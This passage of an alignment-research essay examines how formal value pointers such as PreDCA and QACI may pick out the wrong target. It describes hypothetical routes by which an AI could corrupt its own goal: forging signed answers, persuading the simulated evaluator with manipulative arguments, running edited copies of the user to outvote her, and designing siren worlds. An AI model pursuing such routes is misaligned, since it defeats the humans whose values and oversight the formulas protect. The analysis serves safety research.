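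Besides finding the right cubic metre, the program must turn the matter there into a record of what Alice sees and says. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* predicts that this step will be very complicated. If the universe is not deterministic, the program also needs bits to specify how the chance events that shaped Alice turned out. A stand-alone model would have to contain the results of those events too, as her memories, so chance narrows the gap between the two without obviously reversing it.

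### What happens to a new question

A program that runs our universe contains the real Alice and predicts her correctly. It becomes a problem when the brain-scan definition puts H in the reflection session, where H receives inputs that Alice never received.

During the recording, the inputs in the formula are the same ones that the universe program generates by itself. A program can therefore treat them in several ways without making a mistake:

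| What the program does with an input | On the recording | In the reflection session |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and prints what Alice did at that moment | Correct | Prints what the real Alice did next, such as eating lunch |
| Writes it into the light that reaches her eyes | Correct | Alice sees the terminal and answers |
| Writes it into the recording device's log | Correct | Alice never sees the terminal |
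| Searches the universe for the place where that input occurs | Correct | Prints whatever follows the nearest match, perhaps a scene in a film |

The designers want the program in the second row. The one in the first row is shorter because it ignores its inputs, so it does not need a procedure for writing them into Alice's eyes. If that procedure takes 100 bits, the first program has 2^100 times the weight of the second.

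The program may read a hospital's disk instead of Alice. The recording is a file on that disk, already in exactly the format the formula uses. A program that reads the disk doesn't need to translate nerve signals into text, so it may well be shorter than one that reads her brain. Once the recording ends, this program prints the next thing on the disk, which could be an invoice.

The designers could try to defeat the programs that ignore their inputs by showing Alice random numbers. Suppose she reads aloud 10,000 digits from a physical noise source. If the noise is truly random, a program that ignores its inputs has to contain those digits, which adds about 33,000 bits to its length. A program that passes its inputs to Alice can read the digits from those inputs, and so can the program that searches for matching inputs. In a deterministic universe the test achieves nothing, because the program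 that runs the universe also generates the noise.

A seemingly more direct remedy is to penalize large computations. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers this for a predictor that should model only a human in a box and not the surroundings. It argues that the penalty would probably not be enough, because a hypothesis about the wider world can reason about that world abstractly, which takes little computation, instead of simulating it.

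QACI also starts from the universe plus an address, but its formula puts each new question into a file, whose boundaries are much easier to define than a person's. Those boundaries do not limit who answers, though. If Alice's employer requires the legal department to approve anything she signs, the department takes part in every hypothetical answer, and the formula refers to Alice and the lawyers together.

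### Notes, teams and employers

Things outside a person's body can sometimes reasonably count as part of her. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in 1998 with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, which someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind. If a formula draws Otto's boundary at his skull, the Otto in the reflection session has lost much of what he believed. Alice with her notes is a similar case, and probably harmless, because her values are much the same with or without them.

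A team or a company is a more dangerous candidate, because it may have goals that none of its members share. PreDCA's agency measure doesn't require an agent to have a single body, and a large organization can score highly because it makes many choices.

Suppose the company has 50 employees who each face 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination of all 1,000 choices wins a contract. If the company wins, it scores 1,000 bits for the goal "win the contract", while Alice's own 20 choices score 20 bits with her colleagues' choices held fixed. A company that works at cross purposes and loses the contract scores 0, since every random policy does at least as well. So the measure ranks a well-run company far above its employees and a badly run one below them.

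If Kosoy's suggested limit on agency were, say, 100 bits, it would exclude the company but not Alice and Bob working as a pair, who score 40. A classifier that recognizes human brains would exclude the company and perhaps the pair, but it might accept Alice with her laptop, including any AI assistant running on it.

Requiring an agent to respond quickly does not help either. The company includes Alice, so whenever she answers the AI in 2 seconds, so does the company. Both then pass the test, and because the rule demands exactly one user, the AI discards the hypothesis. Since every person belongs to larger systems, such a rule could discard every accurate description of the world. The AI could treat overlapping candidates as one when they have nearly the same goals. This works for Alice and her notes, but the AI would still have to choose between Alice and her employer.

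Some researchers would not regard landing on the larger system as a mistake. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes a field of an estimated 5 to 10 full-time researchers who treat institutions, cultures and markets as things to align. They regard cultures as partly agent-like and markets as something like intelligences. *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, an essay by an engineer who works on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), notes that alignment researchers usually give human values a privileged role without asking why values should come from the human level. The designers of a pointer to Alice have already chosen the level of the individual person, but their choice has no effect unless they write it into the formula.

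### Habits and parts of the brain

PreDCA's designers could tell the AI to choose the smallest system that passes the tests, which would exclude the company. Something smaller than Alice might then pass. To read a message and type a reply, she uses her eyes, the language areas of her brain and the areas that control her hands. These parts receive the whole message and respond as fast as she does. Random behaviour almost never produces a fluent reply, so these parts score highly for the simple goal "answer the message". They may not include her childhood memories or her love for her daughter.

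Parts of a person can also want different things. Plato tells of Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses by the road, was disgusted with himself, and finally ran up to them and cursed his own eyes. Someone trying to quit smoking is in a similar position. If the AI treats the craving as the agent, it will correctly infer the craving's goal and bring cigarettes.

The brain-scan definition can pick out a person's habits instead of the whole person if the recording covers too little of their life. Suppose the recording shows Alice answering routine emails. A program that captures only her email habits takes 10^6 bits, while a stand-alone model of all of her takes 10^9. During the recording, she learns that a friend has died and writes something quite unlike her usual replies. The habit program gives those words a probability of 2^(−500), so it loses 500 bits of a lead of almost a billion.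 The full model would catch up only after about two million departures this improbable. In the session, the habit program would keep writing polite replies to whatever appeared on the terminal.

A universe program with a short address could be shorter in total than both of these models. The habit would then no longer be a danger, but the difficulty with new inputs would return. Nobody knows the lengths well enough to say which of the two errors would happen. QACI avoids the problem with habits because the whole of Alice sits down at the laptop on the hypothetical Monday.

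### Behaviour without the goals behind it

A formula can also capture everything that Alice does and still miss what she wants. The central result on this comes from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. If π is the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, a pair (p, R) fits her when

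p(R) = π

The AI knows Alice's policy perfectly in this setting, so watching her longer cannot help. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This theorem holds because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Alice's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even the one that scores her misery highest.

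A preference for simple pairs does not obviously help, because Armstrong and Mindermann can construct degenerate pairs that are very simple:

- The indifferent planner with an empty reward function. Alice wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. An AI that adopted her goal would have no reason to do anything.
- The greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate score, with a reward function that gives 1 point to whatever Alice does and 0 to everything else. On this account she never makes a mistake, so an AI would find nothing to improve in her late nights at work.

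A short operation builds each of these pairs out of π. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than these. Whenever (p, R) fits, the negated pair (−p, −R) also fits, and it is only slightly longer than (p, R).

The paper conjectures that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and supports this with several arguments. A sensible pair has to record how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person's answer can depend on the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from errors and have not found one.

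A reply published online argues that simplicity may be sufficient after all. It compares the problem to physics, where we explain events by laws and starting conditions. Degenerate explanations are easy to construct there too, such as an empty void as the starting conditions and a list of everything that ever happens as the only law. Yet few people conclude that a preference for simple theories is useless in physics. The reply also points out that the paper shows the sensible pair to be complex, but it needs to show that the pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

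Suppose the shortest program for Alice's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. If it works by combining her goals with her way of planning, the sensible pair takes about 1,000,000 bits and the degenerate pairs take slightly more, say 1,000,020, because each has to add some code around that program. Choosing the simplest pair then gives the right answer. But if the shortest program simulates her neurons, the sensible pair also needs labels for which activity counts as a goal and which as a mistake. If the labels take 50,000 bits, the degenerate pairs are much shorter, so one of them is chosen instead.

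In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's authors defended the second possibility. He argued that we choose to treat somebody as a planner with a reward, and that this is not a natural fact about the world. A participant suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now". The author answered that a statement is one more piece of behaviour, and that the AI needs some assumption about when people tell the truth.

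The author also argued that simplicity cannot distinguish the sensible pair from its opposite. The critic objected that this argument would make simplicity useless everywhere, because any theory has a twin with everything negated twice. The comparison with physics seems weakest here, because a doubly negated theory of physics makes the same predictions as the original, so believing it does no harm. An AI that serves Alice takes R out of the pair and discards the planner, so a reversed sign makes it work against her. The extra negations may add a few bits, which would be enough to exclude the opposite pair if the rule takes only the simplest one. If they add 10 bits and influence is proportional to weight, the opposite of Alice's values keeps about a thousandth of the influence.

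PreDCA most needs an answer because it infers a utility function from behaviour. Its measure of agency gives the empty goal a score of 0, since every policy serves that goal equally well. The goal "do exactly what Alice does" is harder to reject. Suppose she makes a million yes-or-no choices, which a program of 100,000 bits can generate, and the measure draws random policies by tossing a coin for each choice. Only one policy in 2^1,000,000 matches her exactly, so g is 1,000,000 bits, and subtracting the program's length leaves a net score of 900,000. Her true goal may take only 1,000 bits to describe, but she makes mistakes, so random policies do as well slightly more often. If this reduces g to 800,000 bits, the net score is 799,000 and the wrong goal scores higher. These figures are invented, but in general, the more mistakes Alice makes, the more the measure favours an interpretation on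 which she makes none.

### The qua problem

Philosophers of language met the same difficulty in the theory that names refer through causal chains. Such a chain might start when Alice's parents point at a baby and say "Alice". They are also pointing at her face, her blanket, her first hour of life and an instance of the human species. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as", because the parents must be pointing at what is in front of them as one kind of thing. W. V. Quine described a similar problem in 1960, in which a linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Pointing alone can't tell the linguist whether the word means a rabbit, the parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life.

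Devitt and Sterelny answered that whoever gives the name must have some category in mind, such as "this person". Causal contact alone does not determine the reference, so even a causal theory needs a little description. Parents naming a child supply the category without effort because they are human and have a concept of a person, but a formula contains only the category its designers wrote down.

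The known schemes define their targets using categories much broader than "person". The brain-scan definition specifies a program, but the recording is equally a product of Alice's habits, Alice herself, the hospital's equipment and the universe. PreDCA's target is an agent, which might be a company or a craving. QACI's target is whatever happens between two files, so it can be a large system by design.

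The designers could add a formal definition of a human being. It would have to be exact wherever two candidates would give the AI different goals, as Alice and her employer would. It would not have to settle whether Alice's glasses or gut bacteria belong to her, because that makes no difference to what she wants. The designers can tell which distinctions matter because they already know roughly what Alice wants, but the AI has to use the definition before it knows this.

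## Landing on the AI itself

A formal value pointer may pick out the AI that Alice launches, or an earlier AI she used to build it, instead of Alice. Alternatively, one of these AIs may write the words that the definition attributes to her. If the new AI's goal depends on its own behaviour, it may be able to give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy.

### An AI that helped build the next one

PreDCA looks for the user among the AI's precursors. If Alice planned her AI and a coding assistant wrote most of the program, the assistant is a precursor too, because it could have refused the work. Even the ability to write one line differently would be enough, because Kosoy's definition depends on whether the AI's own source code would still have run, and changing a line produces different source code. Read literally, the definition covers almost every contributor, including any earlier AI that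 generated training data.

AI companies now build their systems this way. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, use Claude models to write a large share of the company's code. Some of that code presumably has nothing to do with building new models, but Kosoy's test requires only one changed line, so Claude would count as a precursor of its successor even if it had written only a small part of the training software.

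Kosoy's first version of the filter has a rule for earlier AIs found among the precursors. Under this rule, they count as neither malign nor human, so the new AI does not discard a hypothesis because it includes one, and does not adopt their goals. If the filter treated them as malign, the new AI would reject every accurate account of its own development, and if it treated them as benign, the new AI would work partly for the coding assistant.

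The filter is supposed to catch simulators because they are not humans, animals or earlier AIs, but a simulator that is itself an AI might pass as an earlier one. The real history may even contain such a case, because developers test new models in simulated environments and may use an older model to run the tests. The filter would have to distinguish AIs that people built from all others, and harmless test environments from hostile ones. Kosoy hoped that designers would have plenty of information about other AIs, which seems likely for a company's own models and less likely for a competitor's.

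The later version of PreDCA, which picks the user by closeness and may do without the classifier, handles assistants worse. Suppose the AI requires a response within 5 seconds that carries at least 8 bits about each message, as in the earlier example with Bob. An assistant running on Alice's laptop reads every symbol and responds in 0.2 seconds. Alice and the assistant both qualify, so the AI discards the true description of the room. With a limit of 1 second, only the assistant qualifies, and the AI serves the assistant. An upper limit on agency may not exclude the assistant, since the designers have to set it high enough to admit a human and the assistant may score about the same.

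This could be a mild error if the assistant reliably does what Alice asks, because the goal the AI infers for it would resemble hers. But the AI would also infer goals from the assistant's faults. For example, it might conclude that a chatbot trained on user approval, like the one that learned to claim it had booked tickets, just wants approval.

Precursor detection prevents the AI from creating a convenient user after launch. Kosoy pointed out that without it, the AI could build a new agent and make that agent the nominal user. It might start a small program on its own machine whose only goal is to keep a counter above zero. That program would be very close by, and its goal would be very easy to satisfy, but it can't be a precursor because it would not exist without the AI. Precursor detection protects only against agents that the AI itself creates. It doesn't rule out an earlier AI that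 wrote the current one, because the earlier AI is a genuine precursor.

### Forged answers

QACI relies on the signature and does not check what kind of agent wrote an answer. The AI must be unable to compute the signature, even "through superintelligently clever tricks", as Leake and Persson put it. Keeping the method secret would not be enough, because they intend to give the AI a full explanation of the plan, including the mathematics, along with the AI's own code.

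The AI could interfere even though Alice's interval ends before the launch, because the formula looks for answers in the future of an altered Monday. That future may include an altered Thursday on which Alice's team launches the AI. If the AI could sign files there, it could save an answer that rates every action as excellent. The real AI would have a reason to follow this policy because it runs the same program as the AI in the altered world, so both make the same decision.

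The formula's preference for early matches is only a partial defence because Leake and Persson apply it separately to each procedure for reading files out of the world. A procedure that reads Alice's answer file finds the answer she saved on Monday, while one that reads some other place may find only the forgery, however late it appears. How the two procedures compare then depends mainly on their simplicity and computing time.

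Alice's answer has a large advantage if the forgery is far from her laptop. Leake and Persson let the procedures share background information, such as a description of how the laptop stores its memory, so the formula counts that description only once. Suppose the description takes 5,000 bits and a date and memory range take another 60. Once the formula has located the question, Alice's answer takes only 60 more bits. A forgery on a server elsewhere might need 4,000, so its weight would be negligible. But a forgery saved on Alice's own laptop might need only 62, which would give it a quarter of the weight of her answer.

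Even a signature that needs a quantum computer might not stop the AI. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do the same calculations quickly, although most experts believe they can't. Confining the AI to ordinary computers also fails if it can rent time on a quantum computer or persuade someone who owns one. Leake and Persson hope eventually to define the signature so that it formally checks that neither the AI nor the reading procedures are computing it, but they don't have such a definition yet.

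The requirement also covers only the AI that Alice's team launches. Another lab's AI may already be running on Monday, and nobody designed it with QACI's signature in mind. Like Bob, it would have a reason to interfere only on the altered Monday. It could answer in Alice's place if it can compute the signature, or change her draft before she signs it if it can't.

If an AI can forge the signature, the result depends on which AI does it. Alice's own AI would end up with a trivial goal, while another lab's AI could substitute its own goals or its developer's. To prevent both, the signature would have to be too hard to forge for every AI in the part of the altered future that the formula searches, possibly including systems that nobody has designed yet. The designers could limit this to AIs that exist by a deadline, for example by accepting only answers that appear within a fixed number of steps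 of the universe program. They could at least keep those AIs off the laptop.

### The AI inside its own definition

In one version of the brain-scan definition, the person in the session, H, simulates worlds like ours, examines what the AI does there, and outputs a number. The AI's behaviour thus helps determine its own score. This circularity doesn't make the definition meaningless, because the AI is a program of limited size and H, with an unlimited computer, can run it to the end. The AI never runs H and only reasons about what H would do.

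In 2012, Christiano and his readers argued about whether H should run the AI at all. One commenter worried that if H ran it, the AI could make H produce a definition that is easy to maximize, and came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person outputs.

Another participant replied that the AI has no such influence if H doesn't listen to it. The people inside the definition have to avoid letting the AI in, whereas researchers usually discuss how to keep an AI from getting out of a box. On this view, the session should take no input and report its result blindly. Running the outer AI inside the session would add no new problem, because it would be as dangerous as running any other unsafe AI there.

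Christiano agreed about the early stages but not about the end. He wrote that once you are powerful enough "you let the AGI in" (the artificial general intelligence outside the session), because that is how you control it. He saw no real difference between H running the AI and H writing a utility function that refers to the AI. H can watch the AI reasoning about H and reward or penalize it. H could even use the reward to make the AI replace itself with a different sort of agent.

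The critic answered that the AI is supposed to control the final number, since that is its goal, but must not control the researchers who decide how to calculate it. Someone else thought Christiano would treat this as a precaution that the researchers could relax once they understood the theory well enough.

How far H can safely listen to the AI depends on how persuasive it can be. Suppose H would give an honest AI a score of 0.9. The AI knows that H will read its records, so it could instead leave an argument there designed to convince him that the score should be 1. If H sees through the argument, he gives it a 0, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. H has years to prepare and can consult copies of himself before he reads the records, so an early AI with modest computing power would probably fail. But the simulated world also contains later,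 more capable versions of the AI, and H would be wise to stop the simulation before he reaches them.

A blind session avoids this risk, but H then has to write a rule in advance for every situation the AI might face. In the same exchange, one participant doubted that anybody could write a self-contained description of the world or of human values, and thought that observation had to be part of the solution, which would mean that H can't stay blind forever.

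A different remedy changes how the AI counts its own influence. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea of the AI researcher Chris Olah, considers an AI that collects reward from a program that it could rewrite. The AI should choose actions that increase its reward but ignore any effect that they have through changes to the program. One simple rule of this kind scores an action a as follows:

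score(a) = Σ_y P(y | a₀) × E[U(X) | a, y]

Here X is the quantity the AI should increase, U(X) is the value of X, y is a possible state of the protected channel, and a₀ is a harmless reference action. Whatever the AI actually does, it assumes that the channel behaves as it would have under a₀.

In the session, y could be the standard by which H judges the AI. Suppose that if the AI does nothing unusual, H is 99 per cent likely to apply a strict standard and otherwise applies a lenient one. Honest behaviour scores 0.9 by either standard, while manipulation scores 0.2 by the strict one and 1 by the lenient one. If manipulation would make H lenient, an ordinary maximizer manipulates him, because 1 is more than 0.9. Under the rule above, manipulation scores only 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.21, so the AI behaves honestly.

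In Olah's case, the channel is a particular piece of source code that the designers can point to. The channel is harder to isolate in H's case because H learns about good conduct and reads misleading arguments in the same way, by looking at what the AI does. The designers would need a formula that distinguishes an AI that convinces H by behaving well from one that convinces him by other means.

Christiano later preferred a version that relies on real people, whom their AI protects while they decide what they want. Each person judges only their own future, and ideally nobody discovers that they are defining a goal. This removes the strange situation in which H studies the AI from outside, but the AI is now part of the judges' ordinary lives. Christiano also noticed that the judges may be biased. Someone who realizes that the AI made a mistake long ago may not want to report it, since the AI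 would then choose a different future in which that person does not exist. He thought it was unclear how to handle this.

### Answers that an assistant drafted

An AI can shape a person's answers without forging or simulating anything. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values by asking questions could steer the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired or particularly alert, using ambiguous words, or asking leading questions. An assistant that writes the answer and asks Alice to approve it has even more influence, because the answer stands unless she objects.

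Alice's approval of a draft reveals much less about her than her own writing does. If she writes an email herself, choosing among 1,024 equally likely messages, her choice conveys 10 bits. If an assistant writes the email and she accepts nine drafts out of ten, each decision to accept or reject conveys less than half a bit on average, and the rest of the message comes from the assistant. Her rejections and corrections are the most informative, but a record of only the sent emails omits them.

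The brain-scan definition would go wrong on such a record if the designers used recorded behaviour instead of brain data. The simplest program that fits the emails has to reproduce both the assistant's contribution and Alice's, so H may be a mixture of the two that keeps writing like the assistant during the session. The designers can avoid this by recording the drafts as inputs and Alice's clicks and edits as outputs. H then accurately models her as someone who reads drafts and approves most of them, but it gives little indication of what she would write at an empty terminal.

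PreDCA should attribute the clicks to Alice and the drafts to the assistant, because it looks at which programs the universe runs. But it may still infer the wrong goal from her actions. If she accepts whatever the assistant proposes, "do what the assistant suggests" is a short goal that fits her behaviour very well.

QACI cannot distinguish the two. On the altered Monday, Alice has a day to answer an enormous question, and a language model would be an obvious source of help. If she pastes in its reply and signs it, the answer passes every check. Later links in the chain then start from the model's text, and each may ask the same model to improve it. If the new AI is a descendant of that model, its goal comes from suggestions its predecessor made and Alice signed. The designers could disconnect the laptop for the day, but that would not remove opinions Alice had already picked up from chatbots.

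Evidence from 2026 on how far people adopt an AI's views is mixed. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment swayed many readers, while ChatGPT's advice in the lottery experiment did not change how people divided the money. Neither study involved an AI writing in somebody's name. Programming is closer to that situation, since engineers remain responsible for code that a model wrote. But engineers can test code, and people can't test an answer about their own values in the same way.

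It is sometimes fine for Alice to rely on the assistant's judgement. She may accept a draft because it matches exactly what she thinks, or because she learned something from it that she would endorse after long thought. The assistant replaces her only where its contribution changes the goal that the AI receives. The designers could look for such cases by having Alice answer the same questions twice, first alone and then with the assistant, and asking her to explain every difference. She should answer alone first because a draft is hard to forget.

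### An AI with no special viewpoint

Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with another way an AI's goal can end up referring to the AI itself. The usual formal models place an agent outside the world and define everything by what the agent observes. To give such an AI the goal of making Alice happy, its designers have to define her happiness by the AI's observations, such as images from its camera. An AI that controls the camera can satisfy this goal with a picture of Alice smiling.

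A physicalist AI's goal depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, whether or not the AI observes them. The AI's camera has no special importance to that goal, so deceiving the camera doesn't help the AI achieve it.

The theory also makes it meaningful to ask who created the AI. An agent in the usual models takes its own existence as given, so no fact about the past can explain it. A physicalist agent can treat its existence as having a cause and as evidence for one history over another. PreDCA needs this because the idea of a precursor makes no sense for an agent with no origin.

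An AI that is part of the universe also can't hold a complete description of it, since the universe is larger than the AI. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory therefore uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. This lets the AI work out what would follow from each policy without assigning probabilities to its own future behaviour.

None of this removes the four routes described above. If an assistant wrote the AI's code, that is true from every viewpoint, and so is the existence of a forged file or an unedited draft. H can also still choose to run the AI in his session, because the session is part of the goal's definition, not part of the AI's picture of the world.

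The theory does not remove every form of self-reference either. Alice may launch the AI only because she has tested it and predicts that it will serve her, so the AI's policy helps determine whether the AI exists. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone fills a box according to a prediction of what you will choose, and thinks her theory can handle it. The self-reference helps Alice here, since she would never have run an AI that she expected to betray her, but how much it helps depends on how accurate her predictions are.

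A critic of PreDCA also suggested that something inside the AI's procedure for weighing hypotheses might favour subtly wrong models of the user. Practical AIs have to use shortcuts to search for good hypotheses, and those shortcuts could contain processes with aims of their own. Kosoy replied that the AI should use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the correct hypothesis with high probability. She hoped for a theorem that rules out every undesirable hypothesis, and left its exact assumptions to future work.

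## Why ambiguous reference gets worse under strong optimization

The harm from a wrong referent depends on what the AI can do. Suppose Alice's formula gives 99.9 per cent of the influence to her and 0.1 per cent to something else. An AI that only books her meetings would behave almost exactly as if the pointer were perfect. An AI with the same formula and control of vast resources could leave her with a tiny share of them. Greater power also lets the AI create false candidates and find stranger ones, and it gives other agents more reason to impersonate Alice.

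### Small weights and large resources

Some selection rules keep every surviving candidate and give each one influence in proportion to its weight. Suppose Alice has a weight of 0.999, a wrong referent has 0.001, and the AI has R units of resources to divide between them. Alice gets x units and values them at ln(x), the natural logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same to her. The wrong referent simply counts its units. The AI maximizes

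0.999 ln(x) + 0.001 (R − x)

When Alice has x units, one more adds about 0.999/x to the total, and one more for the wrong referent adds 0.001. These are equal at x = 999, so Alice gets the first 999 units and the wrong referent gets the rest.

| Resources (R) | Alice's units | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

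The weights are the same in every row, so designers who tested the AI with 1,000 units would see almost nothing wrong. Alice never has fewer than 999 units, so arguably she only misses out on the rest, which may include the land and energy that other people live on.

The result depends on the two utility functions having different shapes. If the wrong referent also valued its units logarithmically, Alice would get 99.9 per cent of any amount. If both counted units, she would get everything. The bad combination is likely because people tend to care less about each additional unit once they have plenty, while whoever controls a counterfeit can give it any utility function they like.

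### Putting every goal on the same scale

The usual remedy is to normalize the utilities, rescaling each one so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Assume Alice always gets at least one unit, since ln(0) is not finite. With a million units to divide, her utility becomes ln(x)/ln(1,000,000), and the wrong referent's becomes its share of the units. One more unit for Alice now adds about 0.072/x, and one more for the wrong referent adds about 0.000000001. Alice's gain is larger even when she has nearly all the units, so she gets all of them. This holds until R reaches about 10^434, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

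This follows from a general guarantee. By switching from Alice's favourite action to another, the AI can raise the wrong referent's score by at most 1, which adds at most 0.001 to the total. So however powerful the AI becomes, it will never make a switch that lowers Alice's score by more than 0.001/0.999, or about 0.1 per cent of her scale.

The guarantee gets weaker as the wrong referent's weight grows. Of a million units, Alice gets about 65 per cent if her weight is 0.9 and about 7 per cent if it is 0.5.

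It also depends on what Alice's scale includes. Suppose she scores a possible catastrophe, such as the torture of everyone she loves, at −10,000 before rescaling. The 13.8-point difference between one unit and a million is then only about 0.14 per cent of her scale, so she gets only about a tenth of the units even with a weight of 0.999. A counterfeit could get still more by scoring 1 if it receives at least 999,950 units and 0 otherwise. Meeting that threshold would lower Alice's score by 9.9 points, just under 0.1 per cent of her scale, so the AI would meet it and leave her 50 units.

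The designers could set the zero point at what happens if the AI does nothing, but they would then have to decide how to score worse outcomes. If those outcomes all score 0, the AI has no reason to prefer a mild disappointment to a catastrophe. If they score below 0, a counterfeit can claim that everything except its own plan is a million times worse than the AI doing nothing, and the guarantee no longer holds.

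In QACI, the answers are rules that score the AI's actions. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake restricts these scores to between 0 and 1, but a rule need not use the whole range. A cautious Alice might write a rule whose scores run only from 0.50 to 0.51, while a counterfeit's rule uses the full range. With the weights above, the counterfeit could lead the AI to an action that falls short of Alice's best by a tenth of the difference between her best and worst actions. Leake lists possible changes as open work, such as giving extreme scores less weight or giving each rule a fixed number of votes to spread over the actions.

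The rescaling that Leake and Persson apply to the answers from each question location is another kind of normalization. It helps the true location, where a long chain of hypothetical Alices may produce answers that are hard to find, but it also helps false locations. Suppose the true location has 90 per cent of the weight and the answers found there have a total weight of 0.5, while a false location has 10 per cent and its answers have a total weight of 0.001. Rescaling raises the false location's influence from about 0.02 per cent to 10 per cent.

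Leake expects random errors of this kind to matter little, because the rules from correct locations should agree with one another and outweigh the noise. She considers deliberate interference much harder to deal with.

### Manufactured copies

So far the AI has been limited to the candidates and weights it was given. A more powerful AI may be able to add candidates. Suppose the formula finds everything that matches a recording of Alice, asks each match to rate the AI's conduct from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. The AI scans Alice, runs a million copies of her, and edits each copy to rate anything the AI does a 1. If the real Alice gives it 0, the average is still 0.999999. A weak AI could not do this, but one that could make even two edited copies would outvote her. Unlike the AI with the conspiracy videos, it would not need to change Alice's own preferences.

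Normalizing the ratings doesn't help, because it limits each candidate's influence but not the number of candidates. Ignoring duplicates doesn't help much either. PreDCA gives no extra weight to a program for having many copies, but the AI could turn a million copies into a million different programs by giving each one a different favourite number.

Weighting candidates by simplicity is a better defence. To single out one of a million copies, a description needs about 20 extra bits, which divides that copy's weight by about a million. If the copies as a group are as easy to find as Alice, their combined weight is then about the same as hers, and they have about half the influence instead of nearly all of it. But the AI could make its copies easier to find, for example by placing them inside the largest structure in the solar system. If that shortened their descriptions by 10 bits, their combined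 weight would be about 1,000 times Alice's.

If only candidates from before the launch count, the AI gains nothing by making these copies afterwards. Leake says that PreDCA gave her the idea of serving a fixed, past version of the user. In the dialogue, she proposes identifying the AI by another blob and requiring that this blob come causally after the user's answer. Causal order matters more than clock time because the AI could run a simulated office whose calendar shows the right Monday, but the simulation would still be a consequence of the launch.

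A cutoff doesn't exclude candidates that other agents made earlier, and it doesn't cover every kind of forgery. Leake asks whether the many-worlds interpretation might let distant civilizations forge a blob without seeing it. If the blob has a million bits, a civilization that generates one random string of that length produces the exact blob in about 2^(−1,000,000) of its branches. But if Alice's team took the blob from quantum noise, the team also produced this particular string in only about 2^(−1,000,000) of its own branches, so the two penalties cancel. A civilization that generated a trillion strings per branch would then gain a factor of a trillion.

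QACI's two recordings of observations, made before and after the question, should make this harder. If they contained a copy of Wikipedia, for instance, a random generator would have to match every bit of that text by luck, whereas our history produced much of it for reasons, such as the rules of grammar and the facts the articles describe. Leake left this issue to someone who knows more physics.

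### Siren worlds

Searching through more possibilities will generally find a better solution, but if the test is imperfect, it will also find things that pass for the wrong reasons. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) describes an extreme case that he says was inspired by Christiano's scheme.

Armstrong imagines a malicious AI confined so well that it can only propose future worlds. Humans inspect each one, and if they approve, it becomes real exactly as the AI described. The AI's best move is to design a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering. A whole future universe is far more complicated than any inspector's list of checks, so there is plenty of room to hide the suffering. The world might look wrong at first, then gradually seem to show the inspector what they have always valued, and resolve each of their doubts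 in turn.

An unrestricted search through all possible worlds will come across a siren world if one is possible, so the problem can arise even if nobody designs one. H could run such a search in the reflection session of the brain-scan definition, because his computer is unlimited.

Armstrong argues that the search ranks worlds by how good they seem, so the top places go to what he calls marketing worlds, which are designed to impress the inspector as much as possible. This would be true even if good worlds outnumbered the sirens because it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness. Marketing worlds need not hide anything evil, but they may be terrible in other ways. He compares a world of independent happy people with a world of puppets that a superintelligence controls completely. The puppets should win on any scale that an outside observer uses, because their controller can make them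 do whatever scores best.

A test that identifies Alice among a few candidates can fail when the search includes many more. Suppose the designers ask each candidate 100 questions about her life and choose the one with the highest score. Alice gets 94 right because she has forgotten details such as a teacher's name and the year of a holiday. A program that has studied her diaries and photographs gets all 100 right, so the test picks the program. If Alice and Bob had been the only candidates, it would have picked Alice.

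Armstrong's remedy is to search less. The inspectors could choose at random among all the worlds they find acceptable, take the first acceptable one, or search a limited number of worlds. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren (both figures are invented):

| Worlds searched | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of meeting a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | one in a billion |
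| 33.5 million | almost certain | 0.003% |
| 10 trillion | almost certain | more than 99.99% |

The middle row corresponds to Armstrong's suggestion to search only the worlds that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2^25 possibilities. He adds that worlds that depend on important real decisions are more likely to include an acceptable one than random worlds are.

One reader of the post objected that worlds run by an AI whose designers nearly got its values right may pass inspection, and may be far more common than sirens. If ten such worlds pass for each good one, a random choice among acceptable worlds goes wrong ten times out of eleven.

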